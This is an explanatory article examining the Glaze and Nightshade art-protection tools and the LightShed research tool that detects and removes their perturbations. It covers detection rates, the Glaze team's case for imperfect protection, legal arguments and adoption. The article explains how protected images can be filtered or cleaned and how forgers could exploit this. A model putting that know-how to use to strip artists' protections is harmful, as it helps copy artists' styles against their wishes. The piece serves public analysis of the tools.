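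These patterns appear to come from the artwork itself. Martin and colleagues used Fourier transforms to see which waves the tools had strengthened or weakened. They found that the perturbations followed directions already prominent in the artwork, whereas random noise would spread its energy in all directions. On a 3D rendering of a hand, for example, the changes formed a star that matched the directions of the shading. The perturbations also tended to follow edges and changes in light.

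Placing the perturbations along edges in a picture helps hide them from people, who notice a stray ripple more easily in a blank sky than along the edge of a roof. It also makes them easier for a network to predict, because the picture gives clues about where they will be. Kim and Woo had already argued that a network could work backwards from a Glazed picture to its perturbation.

### How LightShed handles weaker and unfamiliar patterns

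Martin and colleagues also tested patterns of controlled strength. They took one clean picture and added six kinds of noise, three random and three based on the tools' perturbations. They then varied the strength of each pattern with masks of different shapes and brightness, which gave 288 test pictures.

| Pattern added to the clean picture | Share flagged by LightShed |
|---|---|
| Nightshade, then Glaze | 100% |
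| Nightshade | 93.8% |
| Fine random noise | 77.1% |
| Glaze | 50.0% |
| Random noise enlarged twofold | 41.7% |
| Random noise enlarged fourfold | 0% |

Martin and colleagues discuss the Glaze and Nightshade figures as if they were detection rates for protected artworks. But the percentages fit counts out of 48, the number of test pictures for each kind of noise (93.8 percent is 45 out of 48), and cannot come from nine artworks. The figures therefore describe patterns added to a single picture, many of them weakened by a mask. They neither contradict the 99.98 percent that Foerster and colleagues measured on real Nightshade images nor show that LightShed misses half of all Glazed art.

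Using Glaze and Nightshade together made the pattern easier to detect. The average entropy in LightShed's maps was 2.46 for both tools, compared with 1.27 for Nightshade alone and 0.91 for Glaze alone. An artist who applies both to get two kinds of protection may therefore also make the picture easier to filter out.

LightShed flagged more than three quarters of the pictures with fine random noise, although no protection tool had produced the noise. Photographs often contain grain from film or a camera sensor, and scanned drawings contain grain from paper. If this grain also triggers false alarms, LightShed's true negative rate on pictures from the web would be below 100 percent. Martin and colleagues did not test this.

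Faint patterns were harder to detect. At the lowest of eight mask brightness levels, LightShed flagged 30.6 percent of the pictures, compared with 72.2 percent at the middle levels. Faint perturbations may be of little use to artists, though, because they also change the encoder's description of the picture less, so a model that trains on the picture will probably learn something close to the truth. A useful perturbation would have to be strong enough to mislead the model but faint enough to escape the detector. The experiment doesn't show whether a perturbation can do both, because nobody trained an image generator on the test pictures.

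LightShed missed coarse random noise completely, probably because it had learned to look for a different kind of pattern. But random noise can't do the job of Glaze or Nightshade, because it doesn't move a picture towards any particular style or object. A better tool would need to be unpredictable and still have a precise effect on the model. Foerster and her colleagues told Fast Company Middle East that perturbations would have to be far more random to stop LightShed, which could make the picture unrecognizable to people. Foerster said the team had considered stronger designs but could not guarantee that nobody would break them in another way.

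A new protection tool would not necessarily require a new detector. Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed generalizes across perturbation techniques, so one model can recognize perturbations from several tools. It also worked on Mist and MetaCloak, two protection tools that were not in its training data. However, Zhao and colleagues describe its removal step as learning patterns specific to each protection scheme. If a tool changes enough to evade LightShed, an attacker can download the new version, make new training pairs and retrain the model.

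### Who can use it

Foerster's team has not released LightShed to the public. *Lightshed Artifact* (2025), the January 2025 record of the project's files, is public, but the files are restricted. Researchers can email Foerster to request the code, and the team grants access only for research. Phillip Rieger, also on the team, told Fast Company Middle East that the team had alerted the makers of the protection tools to the weaknesses, and that LightShed "wasn't intended as a real attack".

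The restriction keeps casual forgers from using this program. It offers less protection against determined ones, since the principle is public and the training data comes from free tools. Kim and Woo also withheld their code after the Glaze team did not answer their messages, but a different group developed a similar method within a year.

### Discarding protected pictures or cleaning them

If the company in the example above discarded every flagged picture, it would lose only 1 percent of its million pictures, and even with 990 false alarms the loss would grow by less than a tenth of a percent of the total. Cleaning the flagged pictures instead would take extra work and could leave some poison behind, so it makes sense mainly when the company wants those particular pictures, perhaps because they are unusually good or show something rare.

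Shan told Keegan in 2023 that if companies filter out the poisoned pictures, "we also win", because the artists did not want those pictures in the training data. For artists with that aim, a reliable detector makes Nightshade work like an opt-out request that companies have a selfish reason to honour. But the request covers only the protected files, so older pictures and unprotected copies on other websites can still go into the training set.

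If LightShed's removal step works as well as Foerster and colleagues report, it also takes away the opt-out, because a company can clean the picture and train on it with little or no damage to its model. For an artist who wants to stay out of training sets, this is worse than filtering, which excludes the picture and so gives the artist much of what they wanted.

With Glaze, a good detector alone would be enough to copy the style of an artist who also has unprotected work online, and many artists have years of it. When the Chicago group tested collections that were only a quarter Glazed, the forger trained on the whole mixture. A forger with a good detector could discard the Glazed images instead. If an artist had 80 pictures online and 20 were Glazed, the forger could fine-tune on the other 60. The forger would have to remove the perturbation only if the artist had Glazed everything.

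## The Glaze team's case for imperfect protection, and the case against it

The Chicago group has never promised artists that its tools would work permanently. In conference slides from August 2023, five months after Glaze came out, the Glaze Project listed stronger attacks as a possibility and planned further updates. On its website, the team calls Glaze "not a permanent solution" and acknowledges that a future algorithm could expose art that was safe when the artist posted it. It also warns that Glaze does little or nothing for styles that image generators already know, such as impressionism, Van Gogh or the anime look of the game *Genshin Impact*. The team also considers Nightshade "unlikely to stay future proof over long periods of time", according to a passage from the tool's site quoted by The American Genius.

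The team sounds much more confident higher up on the same Glaze page. It lists seven things a forger might try, including screenshots, cropping, compression and added noise, and says that none of them breaks Glaze. However, Hönig and colleagues found that adding noise alone significantly reduced the protection. Noisy upscaling reduced it more, and the team acknowledges further down the page that this attack had significant results. An artist who reads only the list could easily conclude that adding noise doesn't help forgers.

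### Four claims in defence of an imperfect tool

The team defended its approach in June 2024, in the Glaze site's reply to Hönig and colleagues, and has added to the argument in interviews. It rests on four claims:

- Style mimicry harms artists now.
- Courts and legislators will take years to help them.
- Security tools can be useful without a guarantee that they will keep working.
- If protected art makes scraping expensive enough, AI companies will pay for licences instead.

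Critics hardly dispute the first two. The team describes artists losing commissions while poor copies of their work damage their reputations, and has heard from art schools about falling enrolment, though it gives no figures. Requests not to scrape have not kept scrapers away either. Nanda (2026), in *Singapore photographer fights AI art scraping threats*, reports that AI scrapers targeted Cara, a social platform for artists, three times in August 2026, although the site used tags to ask AI developers not to scrape it.

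The courts have been slow. The painter Karla Ortiz and two other artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and two other companies in January 2023, and the case was still pending in March 2025, when Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* appeared.

The team presents Glaze as a stopgap while the law develops, but the law may never prevent what Glaze is meant to prevent, the imitation of an artist's style. Copyright protects particular works, not styles. Legal analysts noted this in 2025, when ChatGPT users began making pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli, according to the University of Cambridge's announcement of LightShed. Courts could decide that companies need permission to train on a painting and still leave people free to imitate the painter. Artists would then need technical protection indefinitely, and the team says it can't offer that.

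### Where the comparison with spam filters fails

The team points out that people use spam filters, virus scanners and firewalls even though none is future-proof. When attackers get past one, its makers issue an update that makes it useful again. The team likewise expects artists to install new versions of Glaze and process their pictures again.

However, a new version of Glaze does nothing for a picture that a forger has already saved. With a spam filter, little is lost if some junk gets through, and an update still protects the next message. Hönig and colleagues add that an internet archive may keep the old version of a picture even if the artist replaces it everywhere else. A closer comparison is an encrypted letter that a spy copies and stores until somebody breaks the cipher.

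Updates are also less useful for protecting a style than for protecting a single picture. Suppose an illustrator posted 20 drawings protected with Glaze 1.1 and later posted 20 more with Glaze 2.1. Hönig and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 18 pictures per artist, so the first batch is large enough for a forger. Even if version 2.1 resisted every attack, the forger could ignore the newer drawings and learn the style from the older ones. The update would help mainly if the illustrator's style had since changed, or if the forger could find only the newer work.

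People also notice when a spam filter fails, because the spam turns up in their inbox. Artists get no such signal from Glaze, and a forger has no reason to tell them that it failed.

Even temporary protection helps an artist who depends on commissions this year if forgers need another two years to catch up, particularly if few of them keep old files. But Hönig and colleagues think forgers could have beaten the protection tools from the day they came out, because the researchers' most successful methods used techniques that already existed by then. It is unknown whether any forger did so.

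### Can a weak tool be worse than none?

In its reply, the Glaze team says Hönig and colleagues believe that nobody should develop or release protective tools that might one day break, and that "imperfect protection is worse than no protection at all". Hönig and colleagues make a narrower claim in their paper, that insecure tools "may mislead artists to believe it is safe to release their work", which could leave those artists worse off than if they had been cautious. The harm therefore depends on artists changing what they post. The researchers also don't oppose protection as such, since they call for alternatives and say they hope for better non-technical measures.

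The team's summary has some basis, though. Hönig and colleagues also want developers of heavily publicized tools to give users "exceptionally high degrees of confidence" that the tools work, and they doubt that any tool of this kind can provide it. A developer who accepted both points would probably not release Glaze. But that judgement applies to one kind of tool and doesn't imply that every imperfect defence does harm.

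Whether Glaze leaves an artist worse off depends on what the artist would have done without it. Many illustrators have to keep their work online because clients find them there. For them, even weak protection is a small gain, minus the time it takes to apply and any loss in picture quality. An artist who would otherwise have kept the work private can end up worse off, because they exposed it in the belief that Glaze would protect it.

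This second group exists, and the team set out to help it. About half of the artists in the original Glaze survey had reduced what they posted or expected to. AIPressRoom, in a repost of an October 2023 article, describes the artist Autumn Beverly, who had begun posting again because of the tools. The team would count that as a success, and if the protection holds, she has regained an audience safely. Hönig and colleagues see posting again as the behaviour that creates the risk, because it gives a forger new material if the protection fails.

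Nobody seems to have measured how many artists post more because of Glaze, or how strong they think its protection is. The team says most or all artists understand that this is an ongoing battle, but cites no survey. The LightShed researchers side with Hönig and colleagues on this point, writing in TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) that the tools offer "only a false sense of protection".

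The tools also have immediate drawbacks for artists. Hönig and colleagues object that the tools degrade the published art. For artists who want less visible changes, The Glaze Project's *Nightshade Software User Guide* suggests an intensity below the default, which makes the poison weaker. Processing can also be slow. On a computer without a suitable graphics card, a 20-minute job can take five hours if other large programs are running.

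### Making unlicensed art more expensive

The licensing argument applies more to Nightshade than to Glaze. According to DailyAI, the team wants to raise the cost of training on unlicensed data until paying artists becomes a realistic alternative, and Zhao has made the same case to Scientific American. In the podcast episode *Fighting Back Against AI Piracy with Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng*, he described Nightshade as a way to give copyright "a little bit of teeth". According to The Week's *Nightshade*, he has also compared it to putting hot sauce in a lunch that somebody keeps stealing from the fridge.

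Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University who was not involved in the project, said in an article reposted by AIPressRoom that Nightshade could have a big impact if it made companies more willing to pay royalties. That is a demanding condition, because a company that finds a poisoned picture will buy a licensed clean copy from the artist only if that looks better than removing the perturbation, leaving the picture out, or taking the risk of training on it.

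While few artists use Nightshade, a company loses little by leaving their pictures out of its training data. If most good contemporary illustration carried a perturbation, the company would lose much more by excluding it, so the pressure to license grows with the number of artists who take part. Easy removal would weaken that pressure no matter how many did. Florian Tramèr, one of the researchers behind noisy upscaling, told Tech Monitor that better filters and new model designs would probably counter the poison. Researchers have since demonstrated both in experiments, with LightShed as the filter and the hardened encoder, SRL-VAE, as the new design.

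Companies also still have the images they scraped earlier, which Nightshade cannot affect, as Shan confirmed to The Markup in 2023. It can affect only images they have yet to collect, which matters most for new subjects and new artists.

When MIT Technology Review asked Shan about LightShed in July 2025, he answered, "It's a deterrent." A deterrent can work even if it can be beaten, as a bicycle lock does when it sends a thief to another bicycle. Nightshade deters companies partly because they can't be sure their filters catch the latest version, and a mistake could spoil an expensive training run. The team advises artists not to label their Nightshaded pictures, because model trainers would then find them and filter them out. LightShed makes trainers less dependent on such labels. If it works as well on the open web as it did in testing, it removes much of the uncertainty the deterrent depends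 on.

### Keeping the code closed

The team gives Glaze away but does not publish its source code, "so as to raise the bar for adaptive attacks". With the code, an attacker could see exactly what the program optimizes and design an attack around it.

The experiments by Hönig and colleagues allow a rough check on how much secrecy helps. They had the original code for Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, but the Glaze team was unable to share its code, so the researchers ran the released Windows program without seeing inside it. Noisy upscaling reached a median success rate above 40 percent against all three tools. Secrecy gave Glaze no visible advantage here, because the attack processes finished pictures and uses no knowledge of how a tool made them. LightShed likewise needs only pairs of pictures that the programs produce.

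Secrecy could still hinder other kinds of attack, and it slows down anyone who wants to protect thousands of pictures automatically. But it also makes it harder for independent researchers to find out why Glaze protects one artist better than another, or to check what changed between versions, so artists have to rely more on the team's own account.

### Would removing the perturbation be illegal?

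The Glaze team has suggested that removing Glaze might breach Section 1201 of US copyright law, part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. Section 1201 forbids people to get around a technical measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film disc.

Glaze fits Section 1201's ban on circumventing access controls poorly. The statute describes an access control as a measure that ordinarily requires information, a process or a treatment, applied with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to the work. Anyone can view or download a Glazed picture on a public website without any of these. The Glaze team could argue that Glaze controls a model's access to the style, but copyright doesn't protect style. Section 1201 also covers measures that protect an owner's rights, such as the right to prevent copying, but for those it prohibits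 making and distributing circumvention tools, not circumvention itself. A forger who used a general-purpose upscaler would be hard to pursue under that rule, since nobody designed the upscaler to defeat Glaze.

Plagiarism Today's *Poisoning the AI Well* proposed a different argument in 2023. If the law treats Nightshade's perturbation as copyright management information, removing it would probably violate the same act. But the term covers information attached to a work that identifies such things as its author, owner or terms of use, and a perturbation identifies nobody. The Glaze team also says that Glaze "is not a watermark or hidden message", which is a good answer to people who think a screenshot will remove it but is unhelpful to this legal theory.

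No court appears to have ruled on either argument. For now, the law at most adds uncertainty for a company that removes the protection from pictures, and an anonymous forger is unlikely to worry about it.

### How many people use the tools, and what companies do about them

Artists had downloaded Glaze about 7.5 million times by mid-2025, and LightShed's makers give a total of 8.8 million for Glaze and Nightshade together. One person may download several versions or install a program on two computers, so these totals are not counts of users. They also don't measure how many pictures artists have protected. Glaze runs offline except to check for updates, and it sends no art back to the team.

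WebGlaze, a free web version of Glaze for artists without powerful computers, gives a better idea of active use because each artist needs an invitation. According to Chicago Innovation's *UChicago SAND Lab*, it had only thousands of users when Glaze had 1.3 million downloads, though that count excludes people who use only the desktop program.

Even less is known about AI companies. Stability AI and OpenAI have offered artists ways to opt out of future training, and OpenAI announced in 2025 that it would block some requests for pictures in the style of living artists, but neither measure shows that Nightshade influenced the companies. No major developer appears to have said publicly whether it filters out protected pictures, cleans them or ignores them. Foerster has pointed out that companies might already remove the perturbations without telling anyone, so their silence is weak evidence either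 way about whether Shan's deterrent is working.

### After LightShed

In June 2024 the team responded to noisy upscaling by publishing an analysis and releasing a new version of Glaze, and it promised artists that it would study later attacks and be open about the risks. It has not posted a comparable response to LightShed on its site. A copy of the Glaze page from July 2026, eleven months after LightShed's presentation, still listed only IMPRESS and noisy upscaling as known attacks, leaving out both LightShed and GLEAN.

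By September 2026 the Glaze Project was offering Glaze 2.2, which it advertised for its support of new graphics cards. In both September and November, the latest security change listed on its home page was the one in version 2.1. The picture posts on the project's Bluesky account up to December 2025 announce a new nonprofit called ETCH but don't name LightShed. The team may be working on a defence in private. But its case for imperfect tools relies on repairing them and keeping artists informed, and an artist who checked the site in 2026 would not have learned of the attack.

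The LightShed researchers say they want to help improve protection tools. Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi of the Technical University of Darmstadt described the work as "a chance to co-evolve defenses", with attackers and defenders learning from each other, and Foerster called for a protection plan that starts from artists' needs. One of Foerster's ideas is a watermark that would persist after a picture had passed through an AI model. If the mark survived into the model's output, it might give an artist evidence that a company had used the work, even if it did not stop the model from learning from the picture. That evidence would be more useful in a licensing dispute than against someone who copies a style at home.
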